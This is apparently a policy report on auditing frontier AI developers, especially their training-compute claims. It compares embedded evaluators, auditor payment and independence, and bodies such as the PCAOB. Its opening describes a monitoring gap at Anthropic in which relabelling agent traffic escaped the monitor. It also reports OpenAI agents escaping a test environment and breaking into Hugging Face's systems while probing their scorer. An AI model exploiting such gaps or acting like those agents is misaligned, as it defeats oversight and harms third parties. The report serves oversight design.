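AI developers began hosting embedded evaluators in 2026. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, this was the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems, and it found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

One flaw was that the monitor covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Changing a single setting gave an agent's traffic a different label, so it went unmonitored. METR said this flaw would be "highly non-obvious" to someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. METR also found a bug that left some agents' work unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours.

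Compute records could fail in the same way. If a developer's total includes only jobs labelled as training, it will omit any training job that is mislabelled, and an outsider who sees only the total has no reason to suspect the omission. An auditor who has learned how the labels work can test what happens when a label is wrong.

METR found these flaws in three weeks, so an auditor may be able to learn much of what is useful within weeks. But the evaluator was also new to the systems, and the pilot can't show whether the same person would have found as much in a third year of auditing them.

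The other engagement was an investigation of an incident in July, when OpenAI's internal models escaped from a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, worked at OpenAI's offices in July and August to find out how the agents had behaved and why. They concluded that one of the agents' main motives was to understand how the program scoring them worked.

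The evaluators had planned to stay for two days but stayed for six, because OpenAI agreed to further visits to clear up questions and fix weaknesses in early drafts of the report. They also asked for a more complete set of transcripts than OpenAI had first given them. A remote evaluator could have made the same requests, but might have found it harder to see what was missing.

The evaluators could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. The volume of material forced them to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. At Anthropic, the main limit was scope, since one person examined part of one kind of safeguard.

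Neither engagement set out to check training compute, so neither provides direct evidence about the accuracy of compute claims. METR did touch on compute in a wider exercise covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Charnock and colleagues cite METR's observation that developers differ in how thoroughly they track their internal compute use.

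That finding is awkward for compute accounting, which depends on complete job records. If a developer's logs were poor, someone would have to improve them before a local auditor could use its knowledge of the developer to read them better than a central auditor could. If the local auditor helped design the logs, it would later be checking its own work, which is a common way for auditors to lose their independence.

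### From short visits to a permanent desk

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised an outside team ongoing access, with desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its internal risk-assessment staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues describe only Amodei's commitment as ongoing. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

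Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments run continuously, because developers change their models, tools and monitoring so often that the findings of a short visit soon go out of date. The reference recordings for Kimpson's current meter would go out of date in the same way. A permanent team would see changes as they happened, could check whether the developer had fixed a problem, and would not have to relearn the systems each time.

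The recommendations on access are demanding:

- evaluators should see what the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers can see;
- the developer should grant requests for further information unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and should tell the evaluators that reason;
- evaluators should publish a detailed report at least every three months and keep control of its text;
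- the developer may redact sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

An auditor with the same access as comparable employees would not automatically see compute records. A member of Anthropic's risk-assessment team, for example, may have no reason to open the scheduler logs for a training run. Charnock and colleagues concentrate on how developers use AI internally, and ask for assessments of agent monitoring, agents' security controls and the alignment of models. Their proposals come closest to compute in the work on security controls, where evaluators could test whether agents can obtain chips that nobody granted them and how the developer tracks chip use. Such a test might reveal chip hours missing from the accounts, but it would not measure total compute.

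The paper also mentions checking whether companies keep any future promises about the pace of development. If those promises included a limit on training compute, embedded evaluators would need the allocation logs, the power readings and someone to explain both. Developers and evaluators should settle this when they write the access agreement, since an evaluator who asks for such records halfway through a posting may find that the agreement doesn't cover them.

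The core recommendations on independence in Charnock and colleagues' paper are weaker than the evidence from inspectors would justify. They discuss rotating evaluators between reviews and making them wait before they take a job with the developer or a competitor. But in their final list, they ask for editorial control, disclosure of conflicts, and no significant commercial ties or payments that depend on the findings. The list omits rotation, although familiarity should build up fastest in a continuous posting.

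They are careful because few people can do this work, and a rule that moved evaluators every year might leave some developers without one. They suggest instead that colleagues who are not embedded periodically review the findings. This would catch a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support, but it would help much less against inattention, because a reviewer who reads only what the embedded evaluator wrote down can't see what the evaluator stopped noticing.

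A second evaluator could instead redo a small part of the work from the original records, without seeing the first one's answer. For a compute claim, this might mean choosing 50 jobs from the scheduler logs and deciding whether each one counts toward the total. Two people posted to the same developer on overlapping terms could do this for each other. The results for new inspectors suggest it would be even better if someone who had never worked there did some of the checks.

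Neither pilot lasted long enough to show how quickly an embedded evaluator would lose the fresh look. A restaurant or factory inspector gets to know the staff over separate visits. An embedded evaluator sees the developer's staff every day and might become as familiar with them in a few months as an inspector does over several visits. Or the constant flow of new systems might keep the evaluator alert.

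### Depending on the developer for access

Rotation can prevent an individual evaluator from growing too close to a developer, but the evaluator's employer may have its own reason to be lenient. METR needs access to unreleased models and internal systems for its work, and at present developers decide whether to grant it. If METR replaced its person at Anthropic every six months, each new person would still work for an organisation that wanted Anthropic to grant it access again.

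This can matter even if the developer threatens no one. The March pilot was a one-off, with only tentative plans for a follow-up. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company that can choose when to invite evaluators may invite them when it expects good results. They also discuss exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before the findings came out and might persuade reluctant companies to take part. Under such a clause, an evaluator would know that a harsh report might never come out.

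METR has so far been willing to criticise a developer that gives it access. In May 2026, two months after the pilot, METR (2026) published a review of the part of an Anthropic risk report on the automation of research. Anthropic had argued that the resulting risk of catastrophe was very low, but METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. The reviewers used non-public information from a previous review, so the existing relationship helped them judge the report.

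One critical review is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that access has no effect. Outsiders can't see which questions METR decided not to ask. METR also has an unusually strong reason to protect its reputation, because its findings are useful only if people trust them, so a commercial firm with one large AI client might behave differently.

Auditing compute claims may strain such a relationship more than testing safeguards does. When METR finds a hole in a monitor, the developer learns something it wants to know. A finding that a training run passed a legal threshold brings the developer only duties and possible penalties, so it may be much less eager to invite that auditor back.

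An auditor that checks several developers depends less on any one of them, because it can continue its work if one withdraws access. This is an advantage of a central body, or at least of an evaluator that works across the industry, as METR does. The advantage would not be enough if developers acted together, or if the body needed all of them to take part to compare their results.

A legal right of access deals with the problem more directly. The owner of a nuclear plant has to admit the NRC's resident inspectors whatever they wrote last year. Embedded AI evaluators rely for access only on their agreements and the public promises of the people who run the companies. A multi-year agreement that the developer couldn't cancel because of unfavourable findings would give them some of the same protection, though they would still have to think about renewal near the end of the term.

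## Does it matter more who chooses and pays the auditor?

An evaluator that relies on a developer for access has a reason to stay on good terms with it, and a stronger reason if the developer also pays it. Under the Illinois law, the White House Accord and California's voluntary scheme, developers choose their auditors and normally pay them. The best evidence on how this affects accuracy comes from factories in western India, where researchers changed who appointed, paid and checked the auditors, but many private firms still did the audits.

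### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat requires yearly environmental audits of factories with a high potential to pollute. Under the existing system, each factory chose and paid a private audit firm. The firm measured pollutants in the factory's chimneys and waste water and reported the readings to the state regulator, which compared them with legal limits.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative over two years. Working with the regulator, they took 473 plants, moved 233 of them at random to a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

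- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random sample of the readings, about a fifth of them.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (dust and soot), when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

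Most of the bank studies could show only that one supervisor was stricter than another. Because someone else had measured the same chimneys, Duflo and colleagues could show that auditors had become more accurate. A plant's emissions vary from day to day, so two honest readings will differ, but honest readings would not cluster just under the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully on the plants in the new one. The improvement therefore didn't come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. These firms had the same staff and equipment under both systems, but their incentives to tell the truth differed.

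Many private auditors worked in both groups. The experiment centralised their appointment, their pay and the checks on their work, and accuracy improved greatly without a move to a single auditor. This is strong evidence that a system of several auditors can be made much more accurate. The researchers didn't test a single government inspectorate, so the experiment doesn't show how one would have compared.

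The experiment also doesn't show which part of the new system mattered most, because every plant in the treatment group got randomly assigned auditors, central pay and repeat measurements together. The bonus for accuracy came a year later, so comparing the two years hints at its effect. But by then the auditors had also had a year to learn that the checks were real.

This uncertainty matters for a law like the one in Illinois. If the repeat measurements caused most of the effect, the state could let developers keep choosing their auditors and send someone to redo part of each audit. That reform would miss the main problem if most of the effect came from no longer letting clients choose and pay their auditors. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015, but the experiment had not tested random assignment by itself.

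The incentives in Gujarat resemble those around a compute threshold. In both cases there is one legal limit, and the company paying for the measurement wants a figure below it. Repeating the measurement is harder for compute, however. A second auditor can test a chimney again the following week, but a training run happens once, so a second auditor of compute would have to rely on the same logs or re-run saved segments.

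False reporting would also be harder to spot than in Gujarat, where the cluster of readings under the limit was obvious because there were hundreds of plants. If one of six developers reports 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, nobody can tell from that figure alone whether its auditor has been lenient.

Payment is also not the only cause of leniency. Germany's large banks did not hire their national supervisor, but it still seems to have gone easy on them until the European Central Bank took over. An AI auditor on a public salary could also be too lenient.

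### When auditors compete for clients

If a client can choose its auditor, it can also leave one that is too strict. Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013) studied this in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, using 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they had failed.

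The state restricted what garages could charge for a test, so they could do little to compete on price. They could also compete by being lenient, and new garages seem to have done this to get established. Bennett and colleagues inferred the leniency from pass rates and did not retest the cars. Still, once the comparison accounts for the kinds of cars each garage tests, it is hard to think of a reason why cars would be cleaner where garages are closer together.

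Credit ratings can be checked against later defaults. A rating agency estimates how likely a borrower is to default, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. For decades two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, dominated the American market, until a third, Fitch, won a substantial share. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that as competition from Fitch grew, the two older agencies' ratings rose, matched investors' view of risk less closely and became worse at predicting defaults.

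Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute this. They found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings were already higher for other reasons.

The failures in mortgage-backed securities before the 2008 crisis are less disputed. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe how a bank that couldn't get a top rating for a package of loans from one agency would go to another. They expect AI developers to shop around too if they can.

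These studies are evidence against letting clients switch auditors freely, though they are often cited against having several auditors. If ten firms were assigned clients by lot, they would have no reason to attract them with leniency. A single private auditor might still be lenient if its only client could cancel the contract and go without an audit, as a developer can under a voluntary scheme.

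### The case for licensed private regulators

Some proposals would keep competition because it could improve audit methods. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. The government would set the required outcomes, such as an acceptable level of risk. Each private regulator would decide how to achieve them, and would lose its licence if the companies it oversaw fell short.

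Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, and that leaving the industry to regulate itself would not protect the public. Private regulators could hire specialists and would profit from inventing better and cheaper methods. For compute claims, they might develop a good way to estimate utilisation from outside, which a central body with no rival might never do.

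Proponents of licensed private regulators know that companies would prefer a lenient one. They answer that a lenient regulator would eventually lose its licence, and with it its whole business, because the licence depends on results. This works only if the government can observe the results. If it licenses regulators of driverless cars, it can count crashes. With compute claims, it needs to know whether the auditor correctly judged if a training run exceeded the threshold, and it can't know that unless it checks some runs itself.

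*Both Eyes Open* (2023), by Bova, Di Stefano and Han, uses a mathematical model to explore the incentives in such a market. In the model, companies choose whether to behave safely, private regulators choose how much effort to put into detecting unsafe behaviour, and both gradually copy the most successful strategies. The paper compares two ways for the government to reward the regulators. A "bounty" pays them only when they catch unsafe behaviour. A "vigilant" incentive pays them unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught.

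Bounties for regulators who catch violations can fail, because companies learn how closely their regulator checks. A company with a diligent regulator behaves well, so the regulator catches no violations and earns no bounty for its effort. Bova and colleagues warn that governments could easily choose such incentives by accident.

Suppose, for illustration, that a careful audit costs 3 more than a cursory one, the reward is 10, and developers make false claims only when they expect a cursory audit. With a bounty, neither a careful nor a cursory auditor catches anyone, so the careful one ends up 3 worse off. With a vigilant incentive, the careful auditor gets 10 − 3 = 7, while the cursory auditor misses a false claim and loses the reward if the government finds out. The cursory auditor gets 5 on average if the government discovers half of such misses, and 8 if it discovers a fifth. In this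 example, careful auditing is more profitable only if the government discovers more than 30% of misses.

Gujarat's repeat measurements provided that kind of discovery, and the second-year bonus rewarded accuracy whether or not the auditor had found a violation. A licensing system without repeat checks would depend on an accident or a whistleblower, and a developer wrongly classified as under a threshold may cause neither for years. California's new scheme for verification organisations resembles Hadfield and Clark's proposal, but it doesn't require developers to hire one or require any re-checking.

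### Few clients and few auditors

The market for frontier AI audits is much smaller than the markets in these studies. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues estimated in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) that the organisations doing this work had perhaps a few hundred full-time staff focused on frontier AI. They estimated that METR had roughly 21 to 50 people and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff.

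A shortage of auditors might make them stricter, because a firm with a queue of clients depends less on any one of them. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) point out in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* that a shortage also makes audits slower and more expensive. They worry that the bodies that train and certify AI auditors will compete by lowering their standards. Lower standards would end the shortage by adding auditors who can't do the work, and would give developers someone more lenient to turn to.

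An AI auditor would have so few clients that it would depend heavily on each one. Financial auditors in some countries face limits or extra safeguards when one client provides more than a set share of their fees, typically 10% or 15%. Even an AI auditor that worked for all six companies that signed the White House Accord would exceed both thresholds, since each company would provide 16.7% of its fees if they all paid the same. It would need at least seven equal clients to get below 15% and eleven to get below 10%.

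Brundage and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that AI may need a higher limit. An auditor could also stay under the 15% limit by taking on other kinds of work. If a developer pays it $3 million a year, its total fees would have to be more than $20 million. This favours large accountancy and consulting firms over small specialists. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has already partnered with Accenture, a large consultancy, to set up an evaluation practice. One developer's audit fee would be a tiny share of Accenture's income, but a limit on audit fees doesn't cover other work a consultancy may do for the same developer. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore bar verifiers from selling advice, or help with fixing problems, to companies they evaluate.

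Auditors may also own part of the company. Many people who understand frontier AI used to work for a developer and hold its shares, which are hard to sell while the company is private. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Recent employees who can't yet lead an audit could work on it as subcontractors with a narrow technical task. A compute audit might have one of them explain how the developer labels its computing jobs, while someone else decides which jobs count.

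### What AEF-1 requires

Evaluators have begun to write their own independence rules. Eight organisations, including METR, RAND and Transluce, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025, and its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. According to Brundage and colleagues, payment under AEF-1 should not depend on the results. The standard requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. It also protects their freedom to choose metrics, methods and success criteria, so that a developer can't limit them to its preferred test.

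The forum recommends these conditions as a baseline for contracts between developers and evaluators. A shared baseline would make it easier for an evaluator to refuse bad terms, because competing evaluators would refuse them too. But the standard is voluntary, and disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. Readers who learn that an auditor gets 40% of its income from one developer still don't know how much to adjust the auditor's figures.

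The rule against payment by results also has a gap, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, because an auditor that complies with it, earning the same fee this year whatever it finds, may still fear losing future work. Suppose the auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. If an unwelcome finding raises the chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points, it costs the auditor an expected $3 million, more than this year's fee.

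A developer can also influence an audit through the terms of access it sets, whoever pays. Charnock and colleagues warn that too much control over an evaluator's notes and records could undermine the evaluator's independence. Paying the evaluator from a central fund would not change who held those notes and records.

### Who else could pay?

In an appendix, Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the audited company pay the auditor. Each would give the auditor a payer with different interests, and some of those interests are better suited to auditing compute claims than others.

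| Who pays | Why it might help | Difficulty for compute claims |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | They care about harm, and a FLOP total is a poor measure of it |
| A pool run by a regulator | The auditor has no reason to please the developer | The regulator needs the money and the expertise to choose well |
| Business customers in high-stakes sectors | They want products that work as described | They care more about capability claims, and each may wait for another to pay |
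| A levy run by an industry body | Developers share the cost | Developers may control the body |
| A levy run by an independent body | Developers pay but don't choose | It probably needs a law to make them pay |

Brundage and colleagues think having insurers or regulators pay auditors deserves particular attention. The argument for having insurers pay is stronger for audits of capability claims than for audits of compute claims. An insurer that covers the damage from an AI-assisted cyberattack wants to know what the model can do, but it has much less reason to care whether training took 0.95 or 1.05 × 10^26 operations, unless its policy covers penalties for breaking the law.

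The appendix recommends none of the options, because there is little evidence on how well they work. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026, but neither the Illinois audit nor the Accord provides one.

Some proposals rely on voluntary contributions from developers. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that they pool money in an AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help to start. This would weaken the tie between each assessor and the company it assesses. But the developers could all stop contributing at once, and assessors would know that the fund depended on the developers' goodwill. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's content decisions, has a similar weakness. Meta can't take back the $130 million it put into an irrevocable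 trust for the board, but the board still needs Meta to add more.

Kalkar and colleagues would make contributions compulsory. Their proposal has precedents in American financial auditing, where listed companies must pay fees that support the audit regulator, and in drug approval, where manufacturers' fees help pay for the government's review. A fund administrator, separate from both developers and verifiers, would collect the money and assign the work. Verifiers would submit plans, and a committee would compare prices only among the plans that met its technical and security requirements. A developer could object to an assigned verifier if it had evidence of a conflict or a missing qualification, but couldn't choose the replacement.

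Part of the fund would be a protected reserve for repeating evaluations, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto the repeats. This proposal comes closest to the Gujarat system because assignment, payment and checking are all outside the audited company's control. It differs in using competitive bids as well as rotation, so a committee could come to favour certain firms, which a random draw would not do.

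Whoever pays the auditor doesn't have to be the one who chooses it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an outside review of a financial firm by a "skilled person". The firm always pays for the review, but either the firm or the regulator may appoint the reviewer. An AI regulator could likewise start by appointing the auditor and billing the developer, so it wouldn't need to build up a fund first. The regulator would need to set the fee itself, because otherwise the developer could pay a friendly auditor more than a strict one.

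The fee also has to be high enough. The Gujarat researchers set theirs to cover the cost of careful measurement, whereas England cut its council audit fees before the delays began. A regulator that took over payment and chose the cheapest bidder could remove the auditors' reason to please the developer and still leave them without time to read its logs.

Random assignment also works less well with so few auditors. If only three firms can audit a large training cluster, and one has a conflict of interest and another is fully booked, only one firm is left to assign. Even if all three were available, a yearly draw would replace the auditor two times in three. A draw every four years would cause less disruption, provided the developer could not end the appointment early or choose the next auditor.

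## Which designs combine central and local auditors?

Most published proposals for auditing frontier AI developers split the work between a central body and auditors closer to the developer, but they differ on how to split it. Accountants and nuclear inspectors have worked under such arrangements for decades, so there is some experience of what happens when two bodies share responsibility for the same figure.

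### Splitting an audit into steps

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, split every audit into three steps: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. (Merlin Stein is not the economist whose model of hierarchies appeared earlier.) Different bodies can take different steps. For a compute claim, the first step is mostly writing the counting rules, the second is getting the job logs, chip lists and power readings, and the third is deciding whether the total passed the threshold.

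Stein and colleagues first consider how critical an audit is when deciding who should take each step. An audit is more critical if the risks are uncertain, if outsiders could suffer serious harm, if checking the developer's claims is expensive, or if the auditor has to see sensitive information. Critical work should go to a public body or an auditor it appoints. Efficiency matters more for less critical work, which private auditors may do if they already have the staff and skills, especially when there are many audits. Developers should choose their own auditors only when everyone understands the risks and the test is standardised.

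The idea comes from nine case studies, eight from the United States and one from the European Union that covers large online platforms. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For radio devices such as phones, private auditors collect and judge the security evidence, and public bodies only check the auditors. Across the nine cases, public bodies did more of the auditing where the work was more critical and where a few companies dominated the industry.

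Stein and colleagues say they did not measure how effective any of the nine regimes was. They assume that a regime works well when its auditors suit the conditions of the industry. If governments have often given audits to the wrong bodies, their recommendations for AI would repeat the mistake. Some of their measures are also rough. For example, they estimate uncertainty about an industry's risks partly from the number of pages in its technical standards.

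The scores don't settle which kind of auditor AI needs. Averaged over all the conditions, on a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high), accounting scores 1.43, aviation 2.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. Advanced AI scores anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, depending on what one assumes about its risks. The same reasoning could therefore justify private audits at the low end of that range or government inspectors at the high end.

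Stein and colleagues are nearer the high end. They want public bodies to take part directly in tests that need access to a model's internal workings, and private firms to audit governance, most security and standard benchmarks under public oversight. They estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of staff. They based this on other regulators' staff numbers, scaled to an AI industry worth $25 billion a year, so 40 nuclear cybersecurity staff became the equivalent of 1,250 to 2,000, and 1,800 aviation staff the equivalent of 600 to 900. Because these results run from 600 to 2,000, they support "hundreds" only as an order of magnitude.

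They mention audits of computing resources as an emerging type but don't assign them to anyone. By their test, the work of auditing a compute claim would probably be split between auditors. Adding up chip-hours is cheap and standard, so a private auditor could do it. Re-running part of a training run requires the model's weights and data, so that work would probably go to a public body or an auditor it appoints. Estimating utilisation is not yet standardised, so the developer should not choose who does it.

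The right split may also change over time. Stein and colleagues report that in aviation, medicine and nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies learned from continued access to companies' information and wrote more standardised guidance. Private auditors could then take on some of the work. A central body could audit the first few compute claims, publish what it learned about utilisation and job labels, and then hand routine audits to other auditors.

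### Assurance levels and an auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues would leave most audits to private firms and nonprofits, with a central body overseeing them. Because audits vary in depth, they propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions. Audits at different levels can establish very different things about compute.

| Level | Length | Who audits | Evidence on compute | Undeclared training runs |
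|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One organisation or a small team | The developer's statements about training | Not detected |
| 2, moderate | At least several months | Accredited organisations, perhaps with subcontractors | Samples of training logs, and records of how the developer allocated compute | Not detected |
| 3, high | Several years for the lead auditor | Several accredited auditors | Full compute accounting and continuous monitoring | Major ones detected |
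| 4, very high | Continuous | Several teams, selected independently | Tamper-evident logs, short-notice site inspections, physical tests of sample chips | Even fairly small ones detected |

A level 1 auditor would more or less repeat the developer's own compute figure. A level 2 auditor could check the chip-hours of a declared run, but would have to assume that the records it sampled were typical and that the developer was not actively deceiving it. Only a level 3 auditor would try to account for all the chips.

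Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. The upper levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered level 3 at least very difficult and level 4 infeasible, but thought heavy investment might make level 3 possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027. They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, but level 2 would not reveal a hidden training run.

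At level 3, the lead auditor stays for years, as a local auditor would, but the developer no longer pays it. Other accredited auditors also take part, and an oversight body reads the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself. These safeguards matter because the lead auditor would grow familiar with the developer over several years. Level 3 still depends on the monitoring working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent.

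Level 4 removes the need for much of that trust by requiring teams with "no shared dependencies". This addresses correlated errors, but it may be the hardest condition to meet while so few people understand very large training clusters.

The central body in this proposal is a nonprofit "auditor of auditors". It would set standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation. A government would give final approval to its standards. The nonprofit could pay more than government salaries, which matters because it would recruit from the same small pool of people as the developers. To reduce the risk of capture, Brundage and colleagues suggest that several governments appoint its board members, that many of those members come from outside the AI and auditing industries, and that its funding come from several sources.

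The central body could inspect a local audit by having a separate auditor repeat it with the same access. Brundage and colleagues also want someone to measure how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. That would measure only agreement, so repeating the audit from the original records is a better test of accuracy.

The developer could correct factual errors in a draft audit report and respond to its preliminary conclusions, and the auditor would record any objections. Arbitrators would settle any remaining disputes. If the developer refused access without a good reason, the auditor should assume that the missing evidence would have been unfavourable (an adverse inference). This rule would be especially useful for compute claims, because a developer might otherwise benefit from losing its logs.

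### A standards board

Somebody also has to keep the counting rules up to date. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that publishing a fixed standard for AI audits does harm, because standards multiply, contradict each other and go out of date. They propose a permanent board that revises its methods and gives guidance on new cases. Their model is the board that sets American accounting standards, which issues guidance when companies start doing something the existing rules don't cover.

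For compute, such a board could rule on whether a developer should measure utilisation against the 8-bit or the 16-bit peak, or whether a new kind of synthetic data counts. It would do nothing about auditors who apply a clear rule carelessly.

Manheim and colleagues also point out that a numerical limit becomes a target. If complying with a rule is expensive, companies have a reason to get as close to the limit as they can without passing it. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, more runs would then fall just below it, where auditors' errors matter most.

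They also insist that it must be possible for a developer to fail an audit. An auditor who finds a misstatement should report it even if the developer then corrects it. Suppose a developer first reports 9.3 × 10^25 operations and raises this to 1.01 × 10^26 after the auditor finds a missing training stage. A report that gave only the corrected figure would hide the best available evidence about how reliable the developer's other figures are.

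The board's main weakness, which its proponents admit, is that it would not in itself prevent capture. They want the AI companies to help write the standards, because standards without the industry's support tend to be ignored. Those companies would have strong views on what counts as training compute.

### The American accounting precedent

Company accounting already has an auditor of auditors like the one Brundage and colleagues have in mind, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created it in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Private firms audit listed companies, often for many years, and the PCAOB inspects the firms' work but doesn't audit the companies itself.

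The PCAOB must inspect a firm every year if it audits at least 100 listed companies, and at least every three years if it audits fewer. It publishes more than 150 inspection reports a year, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). The most widely used figure in them is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these rates for the six largest firms:

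| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB found faults in 46% of audits in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Auditors of brokerage firms did worse, with faults in 66% of the audits inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

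These rates don't measure how often the accounts were wrong, because a deficient audit doesn't necessarily mean the accounts were misstated, as the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, notes. An auditor of compute claims could likewise guess the right utilisation without evidence, and gathering plenty of evidence wouldn't guarantee the right figure. The Center also warns against comparing the rates across firms or years, because the PCAOB chooses most of the audits it inspects based on risk and only some at random.

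There is better evidence that the prospect of inspection improves audits. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Lamoreaux compared foreign audit firms whose clients sold shares in the United States, some in countries that admitted PCAOB inspectors and some in countries that refused them. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, but the result fits the Gujarat experiment, in which auditors who expected repeat measurements reported more truthfully.

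The fall in the Big Four's rate, from 20% in 2024 to 8% in 2025, is harder to interpret. EY credits its results to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, while CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests that the regulator may have become laxer. Continuing the earlier trend would have given 14% or 17%, and the estimated chance that random variation explains the drop is about 1 in 14,000. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the drop could still reflect better audits, more lenient inspectors or a different choice of audits to inspect.

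The reports' dates are also odd. A year earlier, all four carried the same date, but in 2026 they were spread over nine weeks. Firms can challenge draft findings before the board and then ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, to review the final ones. Successful challenges could explain both the delay and the low rates. But the law keeps the drafts and challenges confidential, so the post calls this explanation speculative.

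A body that audited AI auditors would have the same problem unless it published how many findings it had dropped between draft and final report. It would also have far fewer audits to review, perhaps six developers' audits in total, whereas the PCAOB reviewed 64 at each of the Big Four in 2025. Even if a fifth of all AI audits were deficient, there would be a 26% chance that none of those six was. Since a deficiency rate based on so few audits would be unreliable, the body would do better to inspect each audit closely than to compile statistics.

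A central overseer like the PCAOB depends heavily on politics. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members. According to Canadian Accountant, the PCAOB's budget fell by 9% and its staff by about 5%.

The PCAOB is also changing its methods. In June its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, set out plans to revamp inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). Inspectors are to spend less time on individual audit files and more on each firm's system of quality control (Vien, *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*). The SEC approved changes to the underlying rule on 2 November. For compute claims, a similar shift would mean checking that an auditor has a sound procedure for estimating utilisation without redoing any of its estimates. Such an inspection could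 miss a procedure that looks sound but gives wrong estimates.

*What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026) reports that the PCAOB also divided its enforcement staff into five units on 10 November, including the Super Intelligence Unit. The PCAOB's legal remit is financial audits, not training compute, although the unit's name suggests an interest in AI.

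### Nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors face a problem closer to compute accounting, because they have to establish that a measured quantity is all accounted for. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material to make them. Operators keep the accounts, and inspectors compare these with what they find and measure. The basic calculation is a balance over a period:

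material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

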